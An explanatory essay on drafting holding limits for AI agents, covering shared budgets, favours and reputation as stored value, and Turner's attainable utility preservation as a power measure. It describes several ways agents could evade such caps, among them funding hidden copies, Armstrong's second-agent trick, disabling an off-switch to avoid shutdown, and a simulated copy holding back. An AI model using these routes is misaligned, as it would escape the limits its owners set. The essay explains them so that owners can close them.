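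An agent might create a copy, send it $8,000 and delete it an hour later. The money would stay in the copy's wallet, where anyone with the key could spend it. The group's total should therefore include the wallets of deleted agents until the owner has emptied them.

Arbel and colleagues propose a more thorough solution, a new legal entity called an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Its human owners would have to disclose their identities, but AI systems would run it, using a digital certificate to authorise each action. The A-corp would hold property in its own name, so a holding limit could apply to it, and copying the agents inside it would not let it hold more. An owner could still set up ten A-corps, but the disclosed ownership would let a regulator add their holdings together. Arbel and colleagues also expect AI systems to share control of an A-corp only with systems that have the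 same goals, to avoid losing its resources to others, but no one has set up an A-corp to test this prediction.

Grouping agents too broadly can also block ordinary work. If a company's agents share a cap, high sales by the sales agent can stop the purchasing agent from buying supplies. An owner can reduce this problem by setting the group's cap well above what its members normally need and keeping a separate gross cap on each member.

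### Budgets that split when agents delegate

If an owner's software creates all the agents, the owner already has a list of the group's members. The software can use that list to keep the group's total allowance from growing each time an agent delegates work.

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) presents an open-source library that does this for tokens, tool calls and dollars. When an agent hands work to another, the software subtracts the second agent's allowance from the first's. An agent with $10,000 that gives a sub-agent $8,000 has $2,000 left. A sub-agent can't have an unlimited allowance for any resource its parent has a limit on, because one unlimited sub-agent would make the parent's budget meaningless.

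An early version, 0.0.3, accepted negative amounts, so a split could increase the parent's allowance. A parent with a $10,000 allowance could have handed over minus $8,000 and ended up with $18,000. If the sub-agent's allowance was then minus $8,000, the two still added up to $10,000, and a check on the total would have passed. A net-worth cap fails in a similar way, because one agent's debt offsets money that another can spend. Version 0.0.3 also let agents continue after their dollar budget had run out. Sikaroudi fixed both faults in version 0.0.4.

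The library counts tokens and tool calls itself but relies on the application using it to report dollar costs, so the dollar budget is only as accurate as those reports. Sikaroudi's experiments tested whether agents asked airline customers for confirmation before changing a booking, so they provide no evidence on how well the budgets work.

Khan tested three sub-agents that shared a budget of 60 units, with each unit worth a thousandth of a cent. Each sub-agent checked that the budget could cover its next call to a language model, but recorded the cost only after the call had finished. In all 30 trials, all three checked before any cost was recorded, so they all went ahead and together spent 69 units. The trials were nearly identical, so they show how the error arises but not how often it would occur in practice.

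A lock prevented the overspending by letting only one sub-agent at a time check the budget and reserve money from it. A consolidated holding limit needs the same protection. Otherwise two agents could both see the same $5,000 of room under the group's limit and accept $5,000 each at the same moment.

Khan's own software divides the budget instead of sharing it. It represents a budget as a value that a program can spend, split or merge but never copy, and splitting it uses up the original. The compiler rejects code that draws on a budget after splitting it, before the code can run. With 60 units, each sub-agent's share was 20, and none could start because each had to reserve 31. With 100 units, all three finished and again spent 69. A correctly written lock also kept spending within the budget, so the advantage of Khan's approach is that a programmer can't leave out the protection by mistake.

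*Agent Contracts* (2026) applies a similar rule while the program is running, so that the sub-agents' allowances can't add up to more than the parent's. The allowances stayed within that limit in all 50 trials with a team of three research agents. But one agent used 56,000 tokens against an allowance of 40,000 before the software stopped it. Model providers report a call's full token use only when the call ends, so a single large call can exceed an agent's allowance even when the combined allowances are within the parent's.

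All of these budgets track permission to spend, but none counts what outsiders owe the agent. If an agent with a $10,000 allowance lends $8,000 to an outsider, its allowance falls to $2,000, just as if it had bought something, and no budget records the $8,000 it is owed. Khan states explicitly that the software guarantees only that nobody can duplicate a budget, not that the software keeps track of value.

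If every payment must go through the budget software and loan repayments don't restore the allowance, the agent can't spend the money it gets back. If the software treats the repayment as a refund and restores the allowance, the agent has stored $8,000 outside the budget for as long as the loan lasted. The borrower could also repay by buying computing time for the agent, in which case the agent would make no payment for the software to check.

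An owner can add a second ledger for claims on outsiders. Any payment that gives the agent a right to get money back creates an entry for the principal owed, and so does any invoice the agent issues for finished work. Only a repayment or a write-off approved by the owner removes the entry. The holding limit would then count the group's cash, its other assets and the claims in this ledger. It should not also count the unused allowance if that is only permission to spend cash already counted.

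## Favours and reputation as stored purchasing power

An owner can list an agent's loans and unpaid invoices in a ledger, but a favour creates no debt to record. Suppose agent A checks agent B's code for free in March, and B translates A's documents for free in April. Neither agent made a payment or gained a right to one. Yet between March and April, A could expect help that it would otherwise have had to buy. A good reputation stores help from third parties in a similar way, since agent C may help A because it knows that A helped B.

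### Kocherlakota's theorem

In *Money is Memory* (1996), the economist Narayana Kocherlakota proved that any allocation people can achieve with money, they can also achieve with a shared record of past dealings. An allocation describes who gets which goods and when. The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Money is an object with no use of its own, and its supply is fixed.
- The record tells each agent the full history of everyone it has dealt with, directly or indirectly.
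- Nobody can commit to a future action, and no court or other outsider enforces promises.
- Everyone knows what the others want and what they can produce.

Kocherlakota (1998), in *The Technological Role of Fiat Money*, explains the idea with three people. John has apples and wants bananas. Paul wants the apples but has no bananas, so he pays John money, which John uses to buy bananas from George. The same exchange can happen without money if everyone can see who has given what to whom. John gives Paul the apples, and George gives John bananas because he saw him do so. George would not have given John the bananas if John had kept his apples.

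The general proof replaces each person's money with an imaginary balance that rises when they give something and falls when they receive something. Others give only to people whose balance would have let them pay. People part with the same goods as they did in the economy with money, because a higher balance will later bring them the same things the money would have bought.

A drafter who caps only money will therefore not necessarily reduce the trades open to agents that remember one another. With a good enough shared record, such agents could in principle make all their usual exchanges under a cash cap of zero.

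But the theorem shows only that a pattern of gifts can sustain itself once everybody expects it, not that agents will adopt one. A pattern in which nobody gives can also sustain itself, because an agent gains nothing by being the only giver.

A shared record can sometimes support more trade than money. Dentler (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Money Is Memory*, describes a market with three types of agent, each of which makes a good that one other type wants. Making the good lowers an agent's utility by 0.2, and consuming it raises utility by 1. The discount factor measures the agents' patience as the value today of a benefit worth 1 next turn. Trade with money requires a discount factor of at least 0.6, but a record that punishes every refusal to produce requires only about 0.43. At 0.7, where both systems work, an agent expects a lifetime value of 0.89 under the record. With money,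 it expects 0.41 if it starts with a coin and 0.03 if it doesn't. Part of the difference arises because agents in the model can hold at most one coin.

The theorem doesn't cover bonds, which depend on someone making the issuer pay, so it has little bearing on formal loans. It does apply roughly to the dollar tokens in many agents' wallets. Dentler argues that a fully backed and transparently regulated token behaves much like ordinary money.

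### How much help an agent can store

Two agents alternate turns. On its turn, an agent can give up c to help the other, who gains b, where b is greater than c. The discount factor is d. Each agent keeps helping until the other refuses, and one refusal ends the exchange for good.

An agent whose turn it is to help will pay c now, receive b next turn, pay c the turn after, and so on. The value of carrying on is

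−c + db − d²c + d³b − … = (db − c)/(1 − d²).

Refusing is worth zero, since no more help will come. The exchange therefore lasts if the discount factor d is at least c/b, which is 0.6 when b = 10 and c = 6.

Now suppose one agent, the creditor, asks for a single larger favour in place of the usual one, and both agents expect to return to normal afterwards. The other agent, the debtor, will agree only if the favour costs it no more than it would lose if the relationship ended. That loss is

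d(b − dc)/(1 − d²).

With d = 0.9, this comes to about 21.8, or 3.6 times the cost of an ordinary favour. The amount depends heavily on how much the debtor values the future.

| Discount factor | Largest favour the creditor can call in (cost to the debtor) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | None, because the exchange does not last |
| 0.6 | 6.0 |
| 0.8 | 11.6 |
| 0.9 | 21.8 |
| 0.95 | 41.9 |
| 0.99 | 202.0 |

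The discount factor, d, includes the chance that the relationship will continue. If there is a 10% chance before each turn that an owner will shut down or replace one of the agents, d cannot exceed 0.9, however patient the agents are.

If each unit is worth $100, the creditor can call in help that costs the debtor up to about $2,180. An agent with ten such relationships could call in almost $21,800 of help, more than twice a $10,000 cash cap.

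Stored goodwill is therefore real, but the creditor can't call in more of it than the debtor would lose if relations ended. Past generosity doesn't raise this limit. An agent that has done a hundred favours at a total cost of 600 can still call in no more than 21.8. It also can't keep making large demands. If the debtor expects another demand for 21.8 on its next turn, the most it will bear now is 9, the present value of the one favour it will receive in between. If the debtor learns that the creditor is about to shut down, it will do nothing.

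These figures are for a debtor that cares only about its own future benefits. An agent trained to be helpful, or one that shares the creditor's goals, might do much more.

### Incomplete records

Real agents won't know the full history of everyone they have dealt with. The economists Luis Araujo and Braz Camargo have studied how much of that history a group can lose before gift-giving stops working.

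*Money versus Memory II* (2009) lets agents see only their current partner's past, and not the past of that partner's partners. It finds that patient enough agents can still achieve the best possible outcome, even if they look back only one period. Agents who refused to help on their last turn then receive help less often on the next. With the numbers above and partners that change every turn, a refuser would get help with probability one third instead of with certainty. That penalty is worth exactly 6, just enough to make an agent willing to help.

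A short record does reduce how much an agent can store, though. In this arrangement a debtor who refuses loses only 6, so nobody can call in a favour that would make the debtor lose more than that. With the full record, the limit was 21.8.

The record also has to show when an agent had a chance to help. If it lists only completed jobs, nobody can tell an agent that refused a request from one that never received any. Logging requests and replies avoids this problem. Araujo and Camargo prove that when the record shows only the help agents gave, the best outcome cannot be achieved if some meetings offer no chance to help. Money can do better in such cases, because an agent that had no chance to earn still has whatever money it held before.

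Not everyone needs a public history. Araujo and Camargo (2010), in *Limited memory and the essentiality of money*, studied a large population in which only a fraction of the members had one, and found a social norm that achieved the best outcome however small that fraction was. *Limited monitoring and the essentiality of money* (2015) concludes that people may not need money even when they can monitor one another very little. A drafter therefore can't assume that incomplete records will prevent agents from trading favours.

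### Tokens and records in the laboratory

In *Money is more than memory*, Bigoni, Camera and Casari (2020) tested whether people use a record as effectively as money. They had 456 students play in anonymous groups of eight. Each period, players met in random pairs, and one player in each pair could help the other. The helper lost 6 points and the other player gained 16, and the roles alternated. Each game lasted 20 periods and then had a 75% chance of continuing after every further period. By the c/b rule, cooperation could last if the discount factor was at least 0.375, so the 75% continuation chance was more than enough.

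Some groups had only a signal showing whether all four pairs had ended the period the same way. Others had four worthless tokens that players could exchange for help. In a third version, the computer kept a balance for each player, which rose by one when the player gave help and fell by one when they received it. Players could see whether a partner's balance was positive, but not its size. A fourth version had both tokens and balances. The table shows how often players helped in the last of five games.

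| Version | New players | Players who had taken part before |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 47% | 29% |
| Recorded balances | 60% | 55% |
| Tokens | 72% | 95% |
| Tokens and balances | 62% | 86% |

Tokens worked better because players could run out of them. A player who refused to help earned no token and usually got no help on the next turn, so the players who helped least also earned least. Recorded balances could fall below zero without limit, but some players kept helping partners who were in deficit, and the players who helped least still earned the most. When Bigoni and colleagues let players create tokens freely, cooperation fell below its level with recorded balances.

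Familiarity with money doesn't easily explain the result. In the first game, groups with tokens cooperated less than groups with no aid, and the habit of trading tokens for help developed with practice.

The experiment doesn't contradict Kocherlakota's theorem, because players saw much less than a full history and the theorem doesn't imply that people will settle on the best outcome available. Araujo and Guimaraes make a similar theoretical point in *A coordination approach to the essentiality of money*. In their model, credit is more efficient than money, but agents still need money because it is easier to coordinate on.

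A cash cap may therefore reduce trade more in practice than the theorem suggests. But software agents could fix the weakness the students ran into by refusing help to anyone whose balance is zero or less. Recorded balances would then work much like tokens, and a developer could give this simple rule to thousands of agents at once.

### Reciprocity among language-model agents

Most of the evidence on language models comes from systems that researchers designed to produce cooperation. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called ALIGN, in which agents post public gossip about each other. The test game was much like the two-agent model, except that no pair met twice, so an agent could benefit from helping only if other agents heard about it. The researchers prompted each agent to pursue its own long-term interest.

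In the version with no fixed end and no gossip, six of the eight language models never helped. GPT-4o Mini helped 36% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8%. In the version with gossip, the recipient posted a message about its partner after each turn, in one of five tones. Cooperation then ranged from 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100% for DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode.

The reasoning models behaved much as the theory predicts. They mostly refused to help when the game had a known last round, and they helped more as the discount factor rose. Some chat models helped even when helping could not benefit them. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

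The agents also used the gossip to protect themselves. When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always refused to help, the others gradually stopped helping it. When they added two attackers that praised each other and slandered everyone else, agents built on most of the models still did better than the attackers. But the agents had to understand the messages. Cooperation dropped sharply when the researchers replaced the gossip with a bare 1 or 0 without telling the agents which was good.

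*Finance as Extended Biology* (Diau, 2025) proposes a simpler design, in which each agent counts how often each partner was helpful or unhelpful and favours partners with good scores. The paper treats credit as delayed reciprocity. Its proposed design is not evidence of how agents behave.

There is much less evidence of spontaneous reciprocity. Zhu and colleagues didn't tell agents whom to help, but they did supply the gossip channel and a step in which agents reflected on their long-term interests. GPT-4o Mini's 36% without gossip was spontaneous, but it looks like generosity rather than a stored favour, because no one could repay it. The closest case to spontaneous reciprocity is the small number of unprompted loans in Zhang and Shang's simulated worlds.

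For now, agents seem to need a way to learn about one another before they can trade favours on a large scale. Many will have one anyway, because online marketplaces publish reviews and agents can often read each other's public work.

### Why accountants leave goodwill out

Companies also have valuable relationships that nobody owes them by contract. A shop with loyal customers is worth more than its stock and fittings, and accountants call the difference goodwill. The international standard on intangible assets, IAS 38, forbids a company to record goodwill that it has built up itself. Its reasons apply closely to an agent's favours:

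- The company can't separate the goodwill from the rest of the business and sell it, and no contract or other legal right creates it. An agent likewise can't sell B's willingness to help.
- The company doesn't control it, since customers can leave. B can refuse too.
- The company can't measure its cost reliably, because the spending that builds goodwill also serves other purposes. An agent that does careful work for a paying customer is also improving its reputation.

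Accountants record goodwill only when one company buys another. Goodwill is the amount by which the purchase price exceeds the value of the company's identifiable assets, net of its debts. A holding limit can make the same distinction between bought and earned reputation. If an agent pays $3,000 for a marketplace account with thousands of good reviews, the account should count as $3,000 toward the limit. If the agent earned the reviews itself, there is no purchase price to use.

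Favours are a reasonable exception to the rule of counting hard-to-measure assets at a rough figure, because the obvious figure is so poor. In the two-agent model, an agent gives up 600 to do a hundred favours, which support a claim of only 21.8. Even that claim depends on the debtor's discount factor, which no auditor can observe. It is more practical to leave most favours out of the total and restrict how agents exchange them.

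### Measures against stored favours

These measures matter mainly for dealings with outsiders. If two agents share a cap because they have the same owner, favours between them move help around inside the group but don't bring in any from outside. Restricting those favours would mostly make the agents worse at working together.

The owner can log an agent's unpaid work for outsiders at its market price and count it as a debt owed to the agent. This exposes an agent that does $8,000 of free work for a partner the week before it needs help. But if every favour counted in full, the log would soon overstate what the agent can call in, and an agent that answers many small questions for free could reach its cap without storing anything useful. A better rule would ignore small favours and flag partners with whom the balance stays one-sided for months. The owner should also keep the log private, because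 a ledger that all the agents can read is the record that Kocherlakota's theorem requires, and publishing it could make favours easier to trade.

**Rotating counterparties.** If an agent has a chance q of getting a new partner before each turn, and nobody tells the new partner about the past, the discount factor in the model falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × (1 − q). With a 10% chance, the largest favour drops from 21.8 to 12.1. Above a one-in-three chance, the exchange stops. But rotation fails if agents share reputations, since the agents in Zhu and colleagues' game cooperated at high rates without ever meeting the same partner twice. Rotation also destroys useful cooperation, because long-term partners know each other's needs and a supplier that expects repeat business has a reason to do good work. Rotation makes most sense where one agent approves another's payments, because the favour could be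 the approval itself.

An owner can limit agents' shared memory by deleting old records or delaying new ones. *Optimal Allocations With Incomplete Record-Keeping and No Commitment* (Kocherlakota and Wallace, 1996) studies an economy with both money and a public record that is updated late. In the model here, suppose the agents change partners every turn and learn about refusals only from such a record. If a refuser can collect one more favour before the news spreads, the largest favour falls from 21.8 to 12.8. If it can collect two, even ordinary favours stop. But limiting shared memory hurts honest agents, which rely on it to avoid cheats, as Zhu and colleagues' agents did with the one that never helped. The owner also can't erase what outsiders remember, and Araujo and Camargo's results suggest that a small remaining record could be enough to keep favours going.

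The owner can require the agent to charge outsiders a market price for its work and to pay for theirs. Help then appears as cash or as an unpaid invoice, both of which can count toward the limit. Two agents could still charge each other $1 for $1,000 of work, so an auditor has to compare prices with the market, which is difficult for unusual jobs.

Requiring prices also blocks some worthwhile exchanges. *On the Origins of Money* (Araujo, Bignon and colleagues, 2022) argues that money prevents exchanges in which someone consumes before they have produced anything. An agent with an empty wallet couldn't get $50 of help today to finish a job that pays $500 tomorrow. Allowing short-term credit, and counting it, would avoid most of this loss. In the paper's model, a government may still prefer money to a more productive credit system because money makes it easier to collect revenue. An owner who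 requires prices similarly gives up some useful exchanges to make the rest easier to see.

The loss could be small among strangers, since people in the experiment by Bigoni and colleagues cooperated more with tokens than with recorded balances. It would probably be larger among agents that already work well together and would have to negotiate a price for every minor request.

For most owners, the best place to start is to require agents to charge for work above a modest threshold, and to keep a private log to catch one-sided free work below it. The pricing rule has to allow for agents already at their cap, which can't accept a fee and so have a reason to work for free and hope for a favour later. If the excess goes to the owner automatically, the agent can charge the full price and stay within its limit.

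## Measuring what an agent could do instead of what it owns

Favours and home-made programs are hard to count because nobody can say what they are worth as possessions. Instead of listing possessions, a drafter could estimate how well the agent could achieve a range of goals from its present position. The estimate would reflect everything useful to the agent, whatever its form, and nothing else.

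Alexander Turner, who devised a measure of this kind, explained the idea in an early online discussion by comparing the dollars he has with the additional dollars he could get within a year if he acted optimally. These amounts can differ greatly. Suppose one agent has $10,000 and no way to earn more. Another has $1,000, a good translation program and regular customers who bring in $4,000 a month after costs. A $5,000 cap on cash would stop the first agent but not the second, which could obtain another $48,000 within the year.

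### Attainable utility preservation

Turner's method is called attainable utility preservation (AUP). Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, presents it as a way to prevent side effects, such as a factory robot breaking expensive equipment on the way to its goal. Turner did not design it to limit wealth. It works as follows:

1. The designer describes the agent's task with a reward function R, a rule that scores each action in each situation. The designer also supplies N auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function.
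2. For each auxiliary goal i, the designer or the agent estimates Qᵢ(s, a). This is the total score the agent could get if it took action a in situation s and then pursued goal i as well as possible. Later scores count for less than earlier ones.
3. They estimate the same total for doing nothing for one step, Qᵢ(s, ∅).
4. The penalty adds up the differences, ignoring their signs: Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.
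5. The agent's reward for its task falls in proportion to the penalty: R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s).

Scale(s) is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so the fraction gives the change relative to what the agent could already achieve. The designer chooses λ, which sets how severe the penalty is. The agent never pursues the auxiliary goals, which serve only to test what it could do.

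The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that expects its operators to shut it down could achieve more of almost any goal by hiding from them, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

Turner tested the method in five small grid worlds, where an agent could, for example, push a crate irreversibly into a corner, bump into a person or disable its own off-switch. The auxiliary goals were random, and as few as five were enough to produce cautious behaviour. The full version, which planned nine steps ahead, avoided the side effect in all five worlds. A version that penalised only losses disabled the off-switch. A later chapter reports success in more complex worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, but these are still far simpler than the setting of an agent with a bank account.

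A holding limit would need a different version of AUP. An agent has to spend money to do its job, so the limit should count only gains in ability and ignore losses. AUP's penalty also sets no maximum, so an agent would still expand its means if the task rewarded it enough. A drafter could set one by capping Scale(s), a term already in AUP that adds up what the agent could achieve on all the auxiliary goals if it paused for one step. The cap could also apply to the average per goal.

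### Swapping cash for credits

Suppose an agent has $10,000 in cash, and the drafter chooses three auxiliary goals: answering research questions, translating documents and buying office equipment. The drafter scores each goal by the dollar value, at today's prices, of what the agent could achieve in 30 days if it pursued only that goal.

Research and translation run entirely on calls to a language model, so $1 of API credit is as useful for them as $1 of cash. Buying equipment takes cash, but the agent could use $3,000 of credit to produce translations and sell them for $2,700. The agent now buys $3,000 of credit and then receives an unexpected $3,000 payment.

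| Moment | Cash | Research | Translation | Equipment | Average of the three goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| After buying credits | $7,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $9,700 | $9,900 |
| After the payment | $10,000 | $13,000 | $13,000 | $12,700 | $12,900 |

Buying the credits makes room for the whole payment under a $10,000 cap on cash, but for only $100 under a $10,000 cap on the average. The AUP penalty gives a similar result. Buying the credits changes the attainable scores by $300 out of $30,000, so the penalty is 0.01λ. Accepting the payment instead of declining it adds $9,000 to a total of $29,700, so the penalty is about 0.30λ.

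If the agent had expected the payment, the measure would have included it from the start, because the agent could have used the money within the 30 days. A measure of ability, unlike the accounting definition of an asset, has to include income that an agent only hopes to earn. An agent with good prospects can therefore reach its cap with little in its wallet.

The measure also covers things that are missed when holdings are counted at cost. A program the agent wrote to speed up its work would raise its score on any goal that involves such work. Favours owed to the agent would count for whatever help its partners would give if it asked.

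The result depends on which goals the drafter picks. If buying equipment were the only goal and nobody wanted the translations, the swap would lower the measure by the full $3,000 and create as much room under the limit as it does under a cash cap. A list of goals can therefore have gaps, as a list of assets can. Turner's success with random goals is only weak reassurance, because almost every goal in a small grid depends on being free to move around.

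Another problem is that comparing an action with a single step of inaction gives too small a penalty when the agent could still take the action later. An agent that could reserve computing time tomorrow gains almost nothing by reserving it today, so the penalty is tiny. Turner gives the example of an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. If it disables the switch on the first step, the penalty is only 1, because after a step of inaction it could still have disabled the switch on the second. A comparison with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 250 at Turner's default discount factor of 0.996. The remedy is to compare the two cases after the agent has hypothetically done nothing for several more steps in each.

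### Armstrong's second agent

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, objected that an agent can build a second agent whose power the penalty doesn't count. The Q-values describe what the first agent could achieve if it tried. If the second agent doesn't take orders from the first, its abilities need not raise those values.

In one of Armstrong's examples, a robot in a grid world has to reach a blue button. The only auxiliary goal is to reach a red button, which is eight moves from the start. This version of the penalty compares the robot's position with where it would be if it had never acted, and applies whenever the robot is less than eight moves from the red button. To avoid the penalty, the robot has to take a 28-move detour. But it could instead build a second robot that walks straight to the blue button in nine moves, passing close to the red one. The first robot stays where it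 started, so it is not penalized. This is faster than the detour if building the second robot takes fewer than 19 moves.

AUP usually compares an action with one step of inaction, and this comparison is even easier to get around. Once the second agent exists, the first can do nothing for ever without incurring a penalty. Only building the second agent could incur one, and the first can prevent that by how it programs the second. For example, the second agent could stand idle for its first two turns, so that its arrival doesn't change how quickly the first could reach the red button. More generally, if the first agent started to pursue an auxiliary goal, the second could help or hinder it just enough to keep the first's score on that goal the same.

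An agent at its cap could use the same trick with money by giving $8,000 to a new agent, programmed to carry on the same work and refuse all further instructions. The first agent could no longer use that money for any auxiliary goal, so the measure would no longer include it. As with gifts between copies, grouping agents by who created or funded them helps only when an auditor can trace the connection.

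Armstrong regards the second agent as one case of a more general weakness: an agent can lower its score by restricting its own future choices. For example, it could lock $8,000 into a contract that pays for only one project. If none of the auxiliary goals resembles that project, the measure no longer counts the money, but the agent can still spend it on exactly what it wants.

### Turner's reply

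In 2020 Turner proposed replacing the auxiliary goals with the agent's own goal. An agent seeks power to get better at achieving its goal, Turner argued, so a penalty on getting better at that goal removes the reason to seek power. A trick that leaves the agent's scores on other goals unchanged no longer helps, because the penalty doesn't use those scores. The revised penalty is

λ × max(V_act − V_wait, 0) / (V_now − Q_wait).

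Each V is the most the agent could expect to score on its own goal from a given point on. V_act starts after the action, V_wait after a step of inaction, and V_now at present. Q_wait is the total the agent could expect if it paused for a step, including any reward from that step. The denominator is therefore what the agent would lose by pausing. The formula leaves out the action's immediate reward, so the agent can do its task without penalty as long as it doesn't become more able to score later. It also ignores losses of ability, as a holding limit should.

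This version deals with the locked contract because the $8,000 still serves the agent's goal and therefore still counts. The change also helped in the off-switch world. An agent that learned by trial and error disabled the switch whenever λ was 1 or less under the original penalty, but only when λ was 0.125 or less under the new one.

An agent can get around this version too, because it still compares acting with inaction. Armstrong described the method to Turner, who credits someone called Ofer with pointing out the problem first. The first agent programs the second so that, if construction finishes on time, the second agent holds the first back for one turn before starting work on the goal. If the first agent pauses and construction finishes a turn late, the second agent starts work at once. Building and pausing then delay the goal equally, so V_act and V_wait are the same and building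 incurs no penalty. Turner listed this as an unsolved problem and thought a better definition of inaction might fix it, but conceded that the problem had survived every other revision, which was some evidence that it was harder than the others.

A more basic problem with basing a holding limit on the reply is that someone has to know the agent's own goal. Turner assumed that the reward function expressed this goal, but has since called it a misconception that reward functions specify a system's goals. Nobody has a formula for V for an agent built on a language model.

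If the owner wants a limit because the agent may have learned the wrong goals, a measure based on the intended goal would leave out the means that serve those wrong goals. A drafter therefore still needs a broad set of auxiliary goals, even though Armstrong's original objection applies to them.

### Positions that cannot be ranked

A measure of ability also assumes that any two positions can be ranked by how much power they give. The philosopher Christian Tarsney tests this assumption in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He describes a position by all the outcomes an agent could bring about from it, and with what probabilities. He then defines "more power" in four ways and asks how an agent with randomly generated goals would choose between two positions, X and Y.

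| Definition | X gives more power than Y if | Choice of an agent with random goals |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers everything that Y offers, and more | More likely to choose X than Y |
| Interiority | X offers an improvement on everything in Y, whatever the agent wants | Almost certain to choose X |
| Permuted inclusion | X passes the inclusion test after some outcomes in Y trade places | At least as likely to choose X as Y |
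| Permuted interiority | X passes the interiority test after some outcomes in Y trade places | More likely to choose X than Y |

Inclusion ranks $10,000 in cash above $7,000, since the agent could always leave $3,000 unspent. Tarsney suggests that extra money, energy or computing power might also meet the interiority test, though only with some idealisation. The permuted definitions can compare positions that have nothing in common. For example, by swapping images and translations, they rank $10,000 of credit for making images above $7,000 of credit for translation, two positions that inclusion cannot rank.

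Inclusion and interiority still leave many pairs of positions unranked. One such pair involves the agent in the earlier example. With $7,000 in cash and $3,000 in credits, it could do $10,000 worth of research or buy $9,700 worth of equipment. With $9,800 in cash and no credits, it could do less research but buy more equipment.

Tarsney proves that no definition can rank every pair of positions and also predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. The proof uses a choice between two positions, shown here with four possible outcomes. In position X, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the other three are equally likely. In position Y, it can raise one outcome's probability to one in two, and the other three are at one in six each.

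An agent that wants to avoid one outcome and is content with the other three prefers X, because that outcome still has a one-in-six chance in Y. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers Y, which gives that outcome a one-in-two chance instead of one in three. Nobody can say which position gives an agent more of the power it wants without knowing which kind of agent it is.

A drafter can still calculate a single number for an agent's power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a review of the formal arguments, describes how Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve valuable states in the future. Tarsney considers another measure, which takes each possible set of outcomes, finds the highest probability the agent could give it, and averages the results. But any such number depends on how different goals are weighted, so one reasonable weighting could put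 an agent just above its cap and another could put the same agent just below it.

Large differences are easier to judge. If an agent's cash, credits and reserved computing time all grow tenfold, its new position includes everything in the old one. Tarsney's definitions also compare positions that one agent might occupy, so they don't directly rank two different agents. Two agents with identical accounts can differ greatly in what they can do with them.

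### An estimate of the next 30 days

Nobody can calculate AUP's quantities for an agent working in the real economy, because calculating each Q-value requires finding the best possible plan for a goal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) lists this among the method's main limitations. It adds that AUP has no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm. The paper's own system replaces the Q-values with scores from overseers, such as smaller models, but it controls individual actions and doesn't measure an agent's means.

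Researchers can estimate a related quantity called empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions influence its future situation. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimated it from text records of agents playing simple games, browsing websites and using software tools. In the games, where they could calculate the true value, their estimates correlated with it at 0.80 to 0.94. But they measured the influence of what the agents actually did, not of what they could have done. An agent that built up a large stock of credits might therefore score low until it used them.

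A rougher substitute would be to estimate the most computing power an agent could buy or run within 30 days without new permission from anyone. Nobody appears to have tested this proposal. The agent from the comparison of definitions has cash, credits, GPU time, equipment and a loan that together cost $18,500. Suppose it also earns $8,500 a month after costs and may draw $500 a month from its owner's card.

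| Source of computing power within 30 days | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash | $10,000 |
| API credits | $3,000 |
| Reserved GPU time | $2,000 |
| Sale of equipment | $900 |
| Expected loan repayment | $1,800 |
| Owner's card | $500 |
| Income after costs | $8,500 |
| Total | $26,700 |

If the agent exchanges cash for credits at full value, the total stays the same. The total also reflects permissions, which a count of assets ignores. Suppose the owner's payment system limits spending to $500 a day. Of the $21,700 available to the agent during the month, it could then spend only $15,000. Together with its existing credits and GPU time, that would give it at most $20,000 worth of computing power.

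Under that spending limit, if the agent bought another $3,000 of credits before the 30 days began, its total would rise to $23,000, because it would still have more money than the system would let it spend. Converting money into credits would therefore bring the agent closer to the holding limit, whereas under a cash cap it gives the agent more room. As with expiring credits, a restriction should reduce the total only if someone other than the agent enforces it.

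An auditor could work out most of the figures from account statements, suppliers' terms and recent sales. The calculation should include any agents that the first agent has created or funded, or Armstrong's objection would apply here too. Future income is the hardest figure to work out, because an agent whose sales suddenly double could exceed its cap without buying anything. The owner could then lower the agent's spending limit instead of turning customers away.

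An owner could also put a copy of the agent in a simulation with the same accounts and permissions, and instruct it to obtain as much computing power as it can in 30 simulated days. The copy might find a route that the auditor had missed, such as reselling its work or asking a partner for help. A low total would be weak evidence that the agent couldn't get more, because the copy might hold back, and simulated suppliers may refuse requests that real ones would accept.

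An agent could temporarily lower its 30-day estimate by lending money for 31 days or reserving computing time that starts next year. A second estimate covering a full year would include most of these holdings, but forecasts of income and prices are much less reliable over that period. A count at cost includes them from the day the agent pays, so the 30-day estimate would work better alongside such a count than in place of it.

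## Writing the limit and checking that it holds

The order in which a drafter settles the parts of a holding limit matters because some parts depend on others. For example, the drafter has to decide how to value holdings before setting the size of an exemption, and a look-back rule only has to cover what the definition misses. The draft below is for an agent whose owner worries mainly about misuse, and its figures are illustrative.

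1. The agent's counted holdings may not exceed $10,000. Agents that share an owner or act together also have a joint cap, which does not rise when they create more agents.
2. Counted holdings include every resource whose use the agent can direct, whoever owns it, and all money that others owe the agent.
3. Each holding counts at its cost or its value in use, whichever is higher. Anything the agent could easily sell counts at its market price if that is higher still.
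4. Up to $2,000 of credits with the agent's usual provider do not count, as long as the agent can neither transfer them nor get a refund.
5. Software checks cash and credits before each payment and after each receipt. The owner counts everything else once a month, on a day the agent cannot predict.
6. Wealth that the agent gave away or sold too cheaply in the past 90 days still counts, unless the owner accepts that it is gone.
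7. An arrangement counts as a holding if it gives the agent much the same use of money or computing power as that holding would.
8. Sellers, providers and borrowers report the agent's balances directly to the owner.
9. Any excess goes to an account of the owner's that the agent cannot draw on.

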